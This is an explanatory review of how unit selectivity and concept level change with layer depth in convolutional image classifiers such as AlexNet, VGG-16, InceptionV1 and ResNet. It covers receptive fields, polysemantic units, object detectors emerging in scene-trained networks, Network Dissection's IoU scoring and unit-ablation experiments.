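# How the Selectivity of Units Changes with Layer Depth in Convolutional Vision Networks

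## Units, layers and selectivity in a convolutional network

A convolutional neural network is a model, used mainly for images, made of a stack of layers. Each layer applies a set of small learned filters to the output of the layer below, and the first layer applies them to pixels. In an image classifier, the last layer produces a score for every category, such as "cauliflower" or "digital clock". Training adjusts the filters' weights until the scores match the labels on a large collection of pictures. Researchers have found that many filters in trained networks respond to recognisable things, such as an edge at a certain angle in one layer or a dog's head in another. They disagree about whether filters near the output respond to one kind of thing more exclusively than filters near the input, less exclusively, or about equally.

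Each filter in the first layer of InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014, covers a square of 7 by 7 pixels. The network multiplies each of the filter's weights by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. It then moves the filter two pixels along and repeats. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this produces a grid of 112 by 112 responses, called the filter's activation map. A unit is one output channel of a layer, meaning the same learned filter applied at every position of the image. Like many papers, this report also calls a unit a neuron, although some authors use "neuron" only for the response at one position.

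Filters in higher layers work the same way, except that they take the activation maps of the layer below as input instead of pixels, which lets them combine simpler patterns into larger ones. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in the middle of InceptionV1 that responds when wheels appear at the bottom of its convolutional window and car windows at the top.

The region of the image that can influence a unit's response at one position is its receptive field. It grows with depth, because a unit that reads a 3 by 3 patch of the layer below also depends on everything that those nine positions depend on. For a simple stack of $L$ layers in which layer $l$ has filters of width $k_l$ and moves them in steps of $s_l$, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the width of the receptive field as

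$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Each layer adds the width of its filter, less one, multiplied by all the step sizes beneath it. In InceptionV1 the first layer has a receptive field of 7 pixels. A pooling layer follows, which keeps only the largest response in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood and moves in steps of two, and this widens the field to 11. The formula then gives 19 pixels for the third convolution, 59 and 91 for the two layers after that, and 235 by the seventh named layer, which is more than the width of the whole image. (Where a layer has parallel branches, these figures follow the widest.)

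Theoretical receptive field sizes are upper limits. Pixels near the centre of the field reach the unit by more paths than pixels at the rim, so they influence it more. According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the effective field has a bell-shaped profile and fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Direct measurements on trained networks also give smaller fields than the formula does. The theoretical limits still constrain what units in early layers can detect. A unit with a 7-pixel window cannot detect a dog's face in an ordinary photograph, however it is trained, but it can be highly selective, or not selective at all, among the small patterns that fit inside the window.

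### Four networks and two training sets

Most of the evidence on how selectivity changes with depth comes from four classifiers published between 2012 and 2015. They are small and old by current standards, but researchers have studied them unit by unit.

AlexNet, from 2012, has five convolutional layers. VGG-16, from *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), has sixteen layers with weights, thirteen of them convolutional, and builds its receptive fields from many 3 by 3 filters. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced InceptionV1, under the name GoogLeNet, in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It starts with three ordinary convolutions, followed by modules that run 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters and a pooling branch in parallel and join their outputs into one layer. ResNet-50, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), has sixteen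 blocks, each with three convolutions and a shortcut that adds the block's input to its output. The blocks form four stages, called conv2_x to conv5_x in the original naming and layer1 to layer4 in a popular code library.

| Network | Layer names, input to output | Units per layer or stage | Final receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | conv1 to conv5 | 96, 256, 384, 384, 256 | 195 |
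| VGG-16 | conv1_1 to conv5_3, in five groups | 64, 128, 256, 512, 512 | 212 |
| InceptionV1 | conv2d0 to conv2d2, mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, mixed5a, mixed5b | 64, 64, 192, 256, 480, 512, 512, 512, 528, 832, 832, 1,024 | 715 |
| ResNet-50 | conv1, conv2_x to conv5_x | 64, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 | 483 |

The receptive fields for AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 come from Araujo and colleagues, and the figure for InceptionV1 is calculated from their formula and the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published. AlexNet and VGG-16 also have pooling layers, such as pool5, which keep the same units at a coarser resolution.

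Proportions are safer than raw counts for comparing layers at different depths, because layers differ in width. The first five layers of InceptionV1 have 1,056 units and the remaining seven have 4,752, so the later layers will tend to have more units of almost any kind.

What a network learns to detect also depends on its training images. ImageNet contains photographs of objects, and Places contains photographs of scenes such as kitchens and corridors. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) used a version of ImageNet with 1.3 million images in 1,000 object categories and a version of Places with 2.4 million images in 205 scene categories. About a hundred of the ImageNet categories are dog breeds, which is one reason dogs appear so often in descriptions of these networks.

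### How researchers look at a unit

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large set of images through the network, rank them by how strongly they activate the unit, and look at the highest-ranked ones. These top-activating images are real pictures, and images further down the ranking show what activates the unit only moderately. The method's weakness is that features occur together in photographs. If every top image shows a dog on a lawn, the unit may respond to the dog, its fur or the grass. The activation map narrows this down by showing where in the picture the response is strongest, but it can't separate the dog from its fur.

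Feature visualization avoids the problem by building an image from scratch. The procedure in *Feature Visualization* (2017) starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's response, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise that response, and repeats. Without further constraints, the result is fine-grained static that activates the unit strongly but looks like nothing recognizable. Practitioners therefore penalise such noise, or slightly jitter, rotate and rescale the image between steps. Since the procedure adds things to the image only to raise the response, the result is evidence of what causes the unit to respond, not just of what tends to appear alongside the cause.

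A single optimised image is narrow evidence, because one run gives one extreme example. For unit 143 in layer mixed4a of InceptionV1, one such image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers optimised several images at once, with a term that rewarded differences between them, some of the results had no eyes, and the common element was fur texture. The top-activating images were consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

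Olah and colleagues recommend using both methods together, since real images can reveal a second kind of trigger that the optimised image missed. The number of real images examined also affects whether a unit appears to respond to a single feature. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) showed a vision-language model between 2 and 50 top-activating images per unit and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. The share of units that passed fell as the number of images rose, and began to level off at around 20. Their units came from transformers, but the same should apply to convolutional networks, because a shorter list is less likely to include an image that doesn't fit.

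### What a unit detects, and how exclusively

A unit's concept level and its selectivity are easy to confuse. Concept level is how complex a pattern the unit detects, on a scale that runs from colours and edges through textures and parts to objects and scenes. Selectivity is the degree to which the unit responds to one kind of pattern and not to others, and each measure of selectivity defines this degree differently.

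A unit with a higher concept level is not necessarily more selective, as two invented pairs of units show. In the first pair, unit A sits in an early layer. Of its 100 top-activating image patches, 60 show vertical edges (door frames, lamp posts) and 40 show printed text. Unit B sits in a late layer, and all of its top 100 patches show dogs' faces. Unit B has the higher concept level and is also more selective. In the second pair, the early unit fires only on vertical edges, while the late unit fires on both dogs' faces and teapots. Concept level still rises with depth, but selectivity falls.

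Researchers largely agree that later layers represent higher-level concepts. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) reports that in InceptionV1, mixed3b represents mostly textures and simple patterns, mixed4c represents things like eyes, leaves and water, which many categories share, and mixed5b represents concepts close to the categories themselves. Researchers disagree about how selectivity changes with depth. Finding many object detectors in late layers does not resolve this disagreement, because those detectors may also respond to other things.

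A unit that responds to one coherent pattern is monosemantic, and a unit that responds strongly to several unrelated patterns is polysemantic, or has mixed selectivity. The standard example of a polysemantic unit is number 55 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, which responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues argue that these patterns have no hidden resemblance, since feature visualization produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately. They distinguish polysemantic units from units that respond to several cases of one thing, such as an InceptionV1 unit that combines two separate pathways to respond to dogs' heads whether they face left or right.

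It is not always so clear whether a unit's triggers belong together. Unit A looked mixed, but many letters contain vertical strokes, whose sides are vertical edges. If the unit stays silent on a line of o's and s's, it is probably an edge detector whose top-activating images happen to contain a lot of text. If it fires on them too, text seems to be a second pattern. Tallying the top-activating images cannot distinguish these cases.

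For animals and objects, whether a unit counts as monosemantic depends on how broadly the categories are defined. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which is monosemantic at the level of mammals and polysemantic at the level of species. No further experiment on the unit would decide between those two descriptions. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise notes that a higher-level concept can often cover a couple of lower-level ones. One of its examples of a polysemantic neuron responds to donuts and carrots, which could both be grouped as food.

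This probably does not affect all layers equally. Everyday language has names for animals at several levels of generality (mammal, dog, terrier) but hardly any names for fragments of curves, so someone judging a unit in a late layer has more freedom to choose a level that makes the unit look pure or mixed.

In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tried to test whether a unit mixes features without relying on how those features are described in words. They looked at units in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50 that contribute to two or more ImageNet classes. Such a unit may be detecting something the classes share, as two breeds of dog do, so they measured how much each unit in the preceding layer contributes to its response for images of each class. They compared the profiles for two classes by cosine similarity, which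 is 1 when the proportions are identical, and called the unit polysemantic if the similarity was below 0.5. Unit 1660, which responds to digital clocks and to cauliflowers, scores 0.47. Few people would dispute that it is polysemantic, but its score is only just below a threshold the researchers chose, so the result still depends on a judgement about how different two features must be to count as separate. The method also needs class labels, and Hesse and colleagues expect it to work better in later layers, which makes it awkward for comparing late layers with early ones.

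Hesse and colleagues point out that mixed units also complicate feature visualization, because the optimised image may show only one of the patterns or blend them into something hard to read. For unit 1660, the image showed cauliflower florets and pieces of clock together.

The usual explanation for such units is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions in its activation space. The overlap causes little interference as long as the features rarely occur in the same image. If this is right, single units may be the wrong thing to interpret, and some researchers instead look for the underlying directions with sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

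Researchers hold three positions on how selectivity changes with depth. The first is that units that detect a nameable thing become more common towards the output, which makes later layers easier to label. The second is that early layers hold clean detectors for edges and curves, while later layers hold more mixed units. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) also reports this pattern between layer3 and layer4. The third is that a unit's layer predicts almost nothing about how easily a person can make sense of it.

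## Object detectors in networks trained to classify scenes

The first strong evidence that detectors for nameable things appear towards the output came from a network trained without object labels. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet from scratch on Places, where it reached 50% accuracy, and compared it with the same architecture trained on ImageNet.

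Scenes make a good test because their parts are fairly clear, while it is much less clear what parts an object classifier ought to learn. People divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth because those parts have functions and names, but a network might do just as well with the top two-thirds of a face. A bedroom consists of objects and surfaces such as a bed, a side table, a lamp and walls, in almost any arrangement, and many of the same objects appear in other scenes. The training label is only "bedroom", so if a middle layer contains a bed detector, training must have produced it as a means of recognising scenes. A convolutional network could instead have learned to classify scenes by texture or overall layout, as earlier computer-vision systems did.

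### Which parts of a picture the scene network relies on

Zhou and colleagues first checked whether the Places network's decisions depend on objects. They divided a correctly classified picture into segments and removed the segment whose loss lowered the score for the correct scene the least. They repeated this until the network got the scene wrong, which left them with roughly the least information it needed. They then replaced the automatic segments with hand-labelled ones from SUN, a database of scene photographs with full object annotations, so that they could count which objects remained.

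The bed remained in 87% of the minimal bedroom images, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Paintings remained in 81% of the minimal art gallery images, carousels in 75% of the amusement park images and bookcases in 96% of the bookstore images.

So the network's output depends on objects, but the experiment can't link that dependence to any particular unit. A layer could represent a bed through a pattern across a hundred units, none of which responds specifically to beds. The procedure also removes segments one at a time without restoring any, so a different order of removal might leave different segments at the end.

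### How much of the image a unit responds to

To find which part of an image drove each unit, the researchers ran 200,000 images, about half of scenes and half of objects, through both networks and picked out the images that activated the unit most. They made about 5,000 copies of each of these images, covered a different spot in each copy with an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels, and mapped how much the unit's response changed. A large change meant that the covered pixels mattered. They then lined up the maps for the top images on the position of the strongest response and averaged them to get the unit's measured receptive field.

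| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, Places network | Measured, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In the Places network, the measured field is 94% of the theoretical width at pool1 and only 37% at pool5. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* later gave a mathematical reason to expect this decline. In a plain stack of identical convolutions, the theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the effective field grows only with its square root. AlexNet is not such a stack, but its measured fields also grow more slowly than the theoretical ones. The pool1 figure is probably slightly too high, because the 11-pixel patch used to measure the 19-pixel window can disturb the unit even when most of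 the patch lies outside the window.

A typical pool5 unit therefore responds to a region about a third as wide as the image. This region is large enough for a lamp or much of a bed, but usually too small for a whole bedroom. Receptive field size varies considerably between units, but the two networks' averages differ by at most two pixels at every layer, so it can't explain why the networks detect different things.

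### Naming what each unit detects

Zhou and colleagues then used the measured fields to crop each unit's 60 top-activating images to the region that had driven the response. They showed the crops to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. For each unit, a worker named the common theme (such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines"), marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, ranging from simple elements and colours to objects and scenes. To catch careless workers, the researchers added three images that produced a strongly negative response in the unit. Workers could not submit the task unless they marked these images as misfits.

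A unit's precision is the share of the 60 images that fit the theme, and the researchers set the threshold for a coherent unit at 75%, or 45 images. Zhou's *Understand and Leverage the Internal Representations of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports precisions of 96% for a legs unit in pool5, 93% for an ocean unit and 84% for a lamp unit. Another pool5 unit, labeled "pool table", had a precision of 70%, so it would not count as coherent.

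The method relied on workers' judgement because no dataset at the time had labels for everything from edges to scenes. The same group later assembled one, Broden, and replaced the workers' judgement with IoU, which scores how well a unit's responses overlap a labelled concept. Precision is a lenient test of selectivity because it ignores every image below the top 60. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that it gives misleadingly high estimates.

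### What changed from layer to layer

About 60% of the units in each layer passed the 75% threshold, but the kinds of themes changed with depth. Workers mostly named simple elements, colours and textures in pool1 and pool2. They named many more objects and scenes in conv4 and pool5, especially for the Places network.

The study found a clear rise in concept level with depth, and object detectors became more common, but late units were no more likely than early ones to pass the coherence test. The test can miss changes in precision, however, because a layer whose coherent units average 98% precision counts the same as one whose coherent units average 78%.

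A later study by some of the same researchers, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), did find a modest rise. It reused the descriptions that three raters had written for each AlexNet unit in the earlier work. The researchers picked the most common description for each unit where the raters agreed, and the one given with the most confidence where they did not. New raters then judged whether it was valid. The table gives the share of all units in each layer whose description was judged valid, and the shares for three kinds of concept, calculated from the published counts.

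| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a valid description | 59% | 49% | 64% | 67% | 76% |
| Colour units | 38% | 18% | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| Texture units | 20% | 21% | 17% | 19% | 9% |
| Object units | 2% | 9% | 28% | 33% | 45% |

Object units are more than twenty times as common in the last layer as in the first. The share of units with a valid description falls at conv2 and then rises, ending 17 percentage points higher in the last layer than in the first. This is weak evidence that later units are more coherent.

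The raters' interface showed only 15 images per unit, compared with 60 in the earlier study, and a description had to fit only most of the patches. Raters also found low-level detectors, especially texture detectors, harder to label than object detectors. A unit that responds to one precise texture with no English name could fail this test even though its selectivity isn't mixed.

### How the training task changes the detectors

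The two networks share an architecture, but their late layers detect different things. In pool5, 15 units of the Places network detect buildings, while 15 units of the ImageNet network detect dogs and several more detect parts of dogs. Zhou counts 151 object detectors among the 256 pool5 units of the Places network and 59 in the ImageNet network, even though only the ImageNet network was trained on object labels.

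One plausible explanation is that a scene classifier can use objects as evidence for the scene, so object detectors are useful just below its output. An object classifier outputs the object category itself, so the layers below can detect parts and textures that many categories share.

Many of the Places detectors respond to only some instances of the object they are labeled with. Zhou and colleagues found six units for lamps, each tuned to a particular type of lamp, and nine for people, which differ in the size or activity of the people they detect. The number of units per object is therefore a poor measure of how many different objects a layer covers.

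The networks diverge gradually, as early layers seem to learn much the same things whatever the task and later layers specialise. For each layer, the researchers ranked their mixed set of object and scene pictures by the layer's average activation and looked at the top 100. At pool2, 55 of these were ImageNet pictures for the ImageNet network and 47 for the Places network. At fc7, a layer after the convolutions that combines information from the whole image, the figures were 78 and 24.

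Places differs from ImageNet in both its pictures and its labels, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Dogs are rarer in photographs of kitchens and corridors, so the Places network had fewer examples to learn from, and detecting dogs was less useful for predicting its labels. Training the same architecture twice on the same pictures, once with each set of labels, would separate the two effects. Detectors can also change later in training. Zhou, Bau and Torralba report in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations* that what units detect shifts when researchers take a network trained on one dataset and continue training it on the other.

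### Why some objects get detectors and others do not

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a network learns detectors for the objects it sees most often. They used 8,220 SUN images that the network had not seen in training, drawn from the same 205 scene categories. After matching the workers' labels to the SUN object names, they found a correlation of 0.54 between how often each object appears and how many pool5 units detect it.

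They then tested whether the number of units that detect an object class is related to how useful the class is for telling scenes apart. For each class, they measured how well its presence alone distinguishes one scene category from the rest, and counted the categories for which it was the most informative object. The correlation between this count and the number of units was 0.84. Based on the squared correlations, frequency alone accounts for about 29% of the variation in the number of units, and usefulness alone for about 71%.

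Walls show why the two measures differ. They are the most common object in SUN, but they do little to distinguish a bedroom from an office because nearly every indoor scene has them. The simplification experiment supports this, since the wall remained in far fewer minimal bedroom images than the bed did. The evidence is still correlational, and a more direct test would be to train a network without the scenes that an object helps to identify and see whether the detectors for that object disappear.

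Using the SUN annotations, the researchers also tested the detectors on more than their top 60 images. They treated a unit's response as a prediction that its object was present and computed average precision, which is high only if the unit responds more strongly to most pictures containing the object than to most pictures without it. This measure differs from the precision calculated from the workers' judgements. The bed detector scored 81%. Mountain and building scored about 47%, sofa 36%, fireplace 23% and wardrobe 13%. Units labelled as object detectors from their strongest responses therefore varied widely in how reliably they detected the object.

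In the Places network, 115 of the 256 pool5 units detect no object. That leaves 141 that do, slightly fewer than the 151 in Zhou's later count. The researchers suggest that the 115 may reflect incomplete learning, or may represent scenes through textures and parts. Some could also be polysemantic. A unit that fires on both beds and waterfalls would have failed the 75% threshold unless one of the two dominated its top images, and workers could not record a second theme because the task asked for only one.

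## Network Dissection and the growth of object detectors with depth

People can feasibly describe the 1,376 units in AlexNet's convolutional layers, but not the units of a network that has tens of thousands. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the human judges with images whose contents people had already outlined and named. Their method treats each unit as a crude program for marking the pixels that show a given concept, and measures how well it does this for each of 1,197 concepts. The results are the main evidence that units matching a nameable thing become more common towards the output.

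### The labelled images

The collection is called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled", and has 63,305 images. Bau and colleagues built it by merging five existing datasets and adding colour names, so that the same images could test both low-level and high-level units.

| Category | Where the labels come from | Average images per concept | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Assigned by a program | 59,250 | 11 |
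| Texture | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | 47 |
| Material | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | 32 |
| Part | Pascal-Part and ADE | 854 | 234 |
| Object | Pascal-Context and ADE | 491 | 584 |
| Scene | ADE | 38 | 468 |

The categories add up to 1,376 concepts instead of 1,197, probably because some words belong to more than one category. "Skyscraper", for example, is both an object and a scene.

Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black". The researchers merged synonyms, ignored positional words such as "left", and dropped any concept with fewer than ten images.

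### Scoring a unit

The method first runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activation map. It pools the activations from all positions in all images and sets the unit's threshold, $T_k$, to the value that only 0.5% of them exceed. Because each unit has its own threshold, the method evaluates every unit on its strongest 0.5% of activations, even if some units' activations are generally much larger than others'.

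An activation map is much coarser than the image (13 by 13 positions in AlexNet's conv5), so the method enlarges it to the size of the labelled image and fills in the values between grid positions by interpolation. It then keeps only the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. They form a mask, $M_k(x)$, for unit $k$ on image $x$. The pixels labelled with concept $c$ form a second mask, $L_c(x)$. The score is the area that the two masks share, divided by the area that they cover together, with both areas summed over the dataset:

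$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include only images with at least one label from the same category as the concept. For example, a unit's score for "striped" depends only on images with texture labels, because other images may contain unlabelled stripes.

Suppose that, over all images with object labels, a unit's mask covers 500,000 pixels, lamps cover 400,000, and the two overlap on 100,000. Together they cover 500,000 + 400,000 − 100,000 = 800,000 pixels, so the IoU is 100,000 / 800,000 = 0.125.

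Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If a unit passes for several concepts, they keep only the one with the highest IoU. They score a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, so fifty units that all detect grass count as one.

The threshold for counting a unit as a detector is low. When a unit's mask and a concept cover equal areas, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough to pass. In the example, the unit scores three times the required value although four-fifths of its strongest pixels lie outside any lamp. Some of those pixels miss because the map is coarse, and one grid position can cover a patch larger than a distant lamp. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of presentation slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues, shows real detectors with similar scores, including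 a lamp unit with an IoU of 0.12 and a car unit with 0.13. According to Bau and colleagues, a different threshold changes the number of detectors but not how the networks rank against one another.

The threshold also excludes very common concepts. A unit's mask covers about 0.5% of the pixels in the dataset, so if a concept covers more than 12.5% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.04 even when the whole mask lies inside the concept. This affects colours most, because every pixel has one of eleven colour names. A colour therefore covers 9% of pixels on average, which limits the IoU to about 0.055, and a unit that responds only to a very common colour may fall below the threshold. This probably lowers the counts for early layers more than for late ones, since early layers have more colour units.

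### AlexNet, layer by layer

Bau and colleagues dissected all five convolutional layers of two AlexNets, one trained on Places and one on ImageNet. In both, colour and texture detectors dominate conv1 and conv2, and more object and part detectors appear in conv5.

The researchers' laboratory, MIT CSAIL, published many of the results unit by unit on web pages whose titles give the totals. The page for conv1 of the ImageNet version is titled *13/96 units covering 7 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. The page for conv3 of a version trained on Places205, the release of Places with 205 scene categories, is titled *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. The page for conv5 of a Places205 version after 1.2 million training steps is titled *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*. The percentages and ratios below are calculated from these totals.

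| Layer | Units | Detectors | Share of units | Distinct concepts | Concepts per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 (ImageNet) | 96 | 13 | 14% | 7 | 7 |
| conv3 (Places205) | 384 | 101 | 26% | 38 | 10 |
| conv5 (Places205) | 256 | 102 | 40% | 64 | 25 |

The rows come from separately trained networks, so small differences between them mean little. But the rise from conv3 to conv5 is large, and it does not depend on a single snapshot of conv5. A second snapshot from the same long training run, MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, has nearly the same totals.

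Of the 13 detectors in conv1, six have texture labels, six have colour labels and one is labelled "sky". The colours are red, yellow, purple and blue. The best unit for white has an IoU of 0.03, too low to count as a detector, as one would expect if common colours are hard to match. The sky unit has a window of only 11 by 11 pixels, which is too small to recognise a sky, so it presumably responds to small patches of smooth, pale colour, which are common in skies. A label therefore shows that a unit's response overlaps with a concept, but the unit may be detecting something much simpler.

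In conv3, 57 of the 101 detectors have texture labels such as "grid", "perforated" and "zigzagged". Another 31 have object labels, covering 11 classes, but 20 of these units are labelled as grass, tree or sky detectors, and a unit could detect those by texture or colour alone.

Zhou and colleagues count 81 object detectors covering 40 classes in conv5 of an AlexNet trained on the 365 scene categories of Places365. Conv5 has detectors for more than three times as many object classes as conv3, even though it has a third fewer units, so layer width can't explain the increase.

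Results from early in training show why the researchers counted distinct concepts. MIT CSAIL's *55/384 units covering 10 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers conv3 after only nine training steps, when the network had learned almost nothing. About 14% of the units already passed the test, many of them as detectors for "chequered". MIT CSAIL's *166/384 units covering 20 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, also from early in training, shows a more extreme case in conv4. There, 43% of the units passed, more than in the trained conv5, but they covered a third as many concepts, and the highest-scoring object units were one grass detector after another.

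So a large share of units can pass even in a layer that has learned little. A layer is less likely to detect a wide variety of concepts without training, so variety is the better measure of what a layer has learned. But it is a less direct measure of selectivity, because it counts the different concepts a layer detects and gives little information about how exclusively any unit responds to its concept.

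### Wider layers and deeper networks

Zhou and colleagues extended the comparison to selected layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) and ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, all trained on Places365. In each network, as in AlexNet, the higher layers contain more object and scene detectors. The researchers plotted both the number of unique detectors in each layer and that number divided by the number of units in the layer.

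In experiments with wider layers, they removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, tripled conv5 from 256 to 768 units, and connected each unit's average activation directly to the output. Accuracy on Places365 stayed within about half a percentage point of the original, but many more distinct concepts appeared in conv5. Widening conv5 further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, barely increased the number of distinct concepts.

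Raw counts therefore favour wider layers up to a certain width. Beyond that, extra units mostly duplicate concepts the layer already covers, so dividing the count by width puts wide layers at a disadvantage. A comparison is most convincing when the layers are equally wide or the later one is narrower, as in AlexNet.

The same problem affects comparisons between whole networks. The next table shows how many object detectors Zhou and colleagues counted in the last convolutional layer.

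| Network and training set | Units | Object detectors | Share of units | Object classes | Classes per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places365 | 256 | 81 | 32% | 40 | 16 |
| ResNet-152, Places365 | 2,048 | 774 | 38% | 84 | 4 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 19% | 21 | 8 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 42% | 75 | 4 |

ResNet-152 covers the most concepts in total, followed by DenseNet (another very deep network), VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG-16 covers the most relative to its width. Bau and colleagues took the ranking by totals as a sign that deeper architectures allow more interpretable units. That claim is about the number of layers in a network, and it could be true even if each network's detectors were spread evenly over its layers, so it is not evidence about the effect of a layer's position.

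GoogLeNet is also irregular near its output. On their project page, Bau and colleagues list each network's two best-matching units for each of five classes: house, dog, train, plant and airplane. All ten of ResNet's units come from its final stage, and nine of VGG-16's ten come from its last convolutional layer. In GoogLeNet, seven of the ten come from mixed4e and three from mixed5b, the last layer and the wider of the two.

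One possible reason is that mixed4e has a map of 14 by 14 positions and mixed5b only 7 by 7, so units in mixed4e can trace an object's outline more closely. This can't be the whole explanation, because the last layer of ResNet-152 has an equally coarse map and contains some of the highest-scoring units. Whatever the reason, a network's best object matches are not always in its final layer.

### Individual units in VGG-16

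Three years later, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, applied a revised version of the method to all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They scored units on images in which a second network, rather than people, had outlined the concepts. They also used the top 1% of each unit's responses instead of the top 0.5%, and kept the score threshold of 0.04.

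The list of concepts also changed. About 80% of its 1,825 entries were parts, because the researchers had split every object into top, bottom, left and right halves. It included materials and colours but no textures or scenes. The counts are therefore not comparable with those from 2017, and units in early layers, many of which had matched textures, had fewer concepts to match. The outlining network also made many errors, with a mean IoU of 23.4% on objects when tested against human labels.

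The last layer, conv5_3, has units that match 51 object classes, the most of any layer, along with 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, conv5_1 has units that match 28 object classes, 25 parts (the most of any layer), 9 materials and 8 colours. Both layers have 512 units and maps of 14 by 14 positions, so neither width nor resolution can explain why the number of object classes nearly doubles. This is probably the cleanest evidence in this line of work that object detectors become more varied with depth, although it covers only the top layers of one network.

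Bau and colleagues examined one of these units, unit 150, more closely. It matches airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although the network was trained only on scene labels such as "airfield" and "hangar". They tested the unit on ImageNet, which was not used in training, by classifying an image as an airplane if the unit's strongest response exceeded a fixed value. This separated the two airplane categories from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything else.

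That result is impressive for a unit that nobody trained to find airplanes, but the unit also responds to other things. If the two error rates are equal, it exceeds the fixed value on 14.4% of the images without airplanes. Since only two of the thousand ImageNet categories are airplanes, about 99 of every 100 ImageNet images on which the unit exceeds that value would show something else. Gale and colleagues likewise found low hit rates or many false alarms among units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection labels as object detectors.

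### Removing units from the network

A unit can match a concept without the network using the match. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must respond to instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. IoU addresses only the first condition.

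The 2020 study addressed the second by forcing chosen units in conv5_3 to output zero, without retraining the network. For each of the 365 scene categories, the researchers measured how accurately the network could still distinguish that category from all the others, where guessing would give 50%. They used the training images to rank the units by how much accuracy fell when each was removed alone, then removed groups of units and measured the effect on separate images.

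For "ski resort", the four most damaging units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed from conv5_3 | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Averaged over all categories, removing the 20 most important units for a category lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, which is close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. Units that were among the top four for many categories tended to have a higher IoU with their best-matching concept.

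*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites earlier work in which removing units selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units. The ski resort experiment helps to explain this apparently contrary finding. The network almost completely lost the ability to recognise ski resorts, but its overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point because that figure is an average over hundreds of categories.

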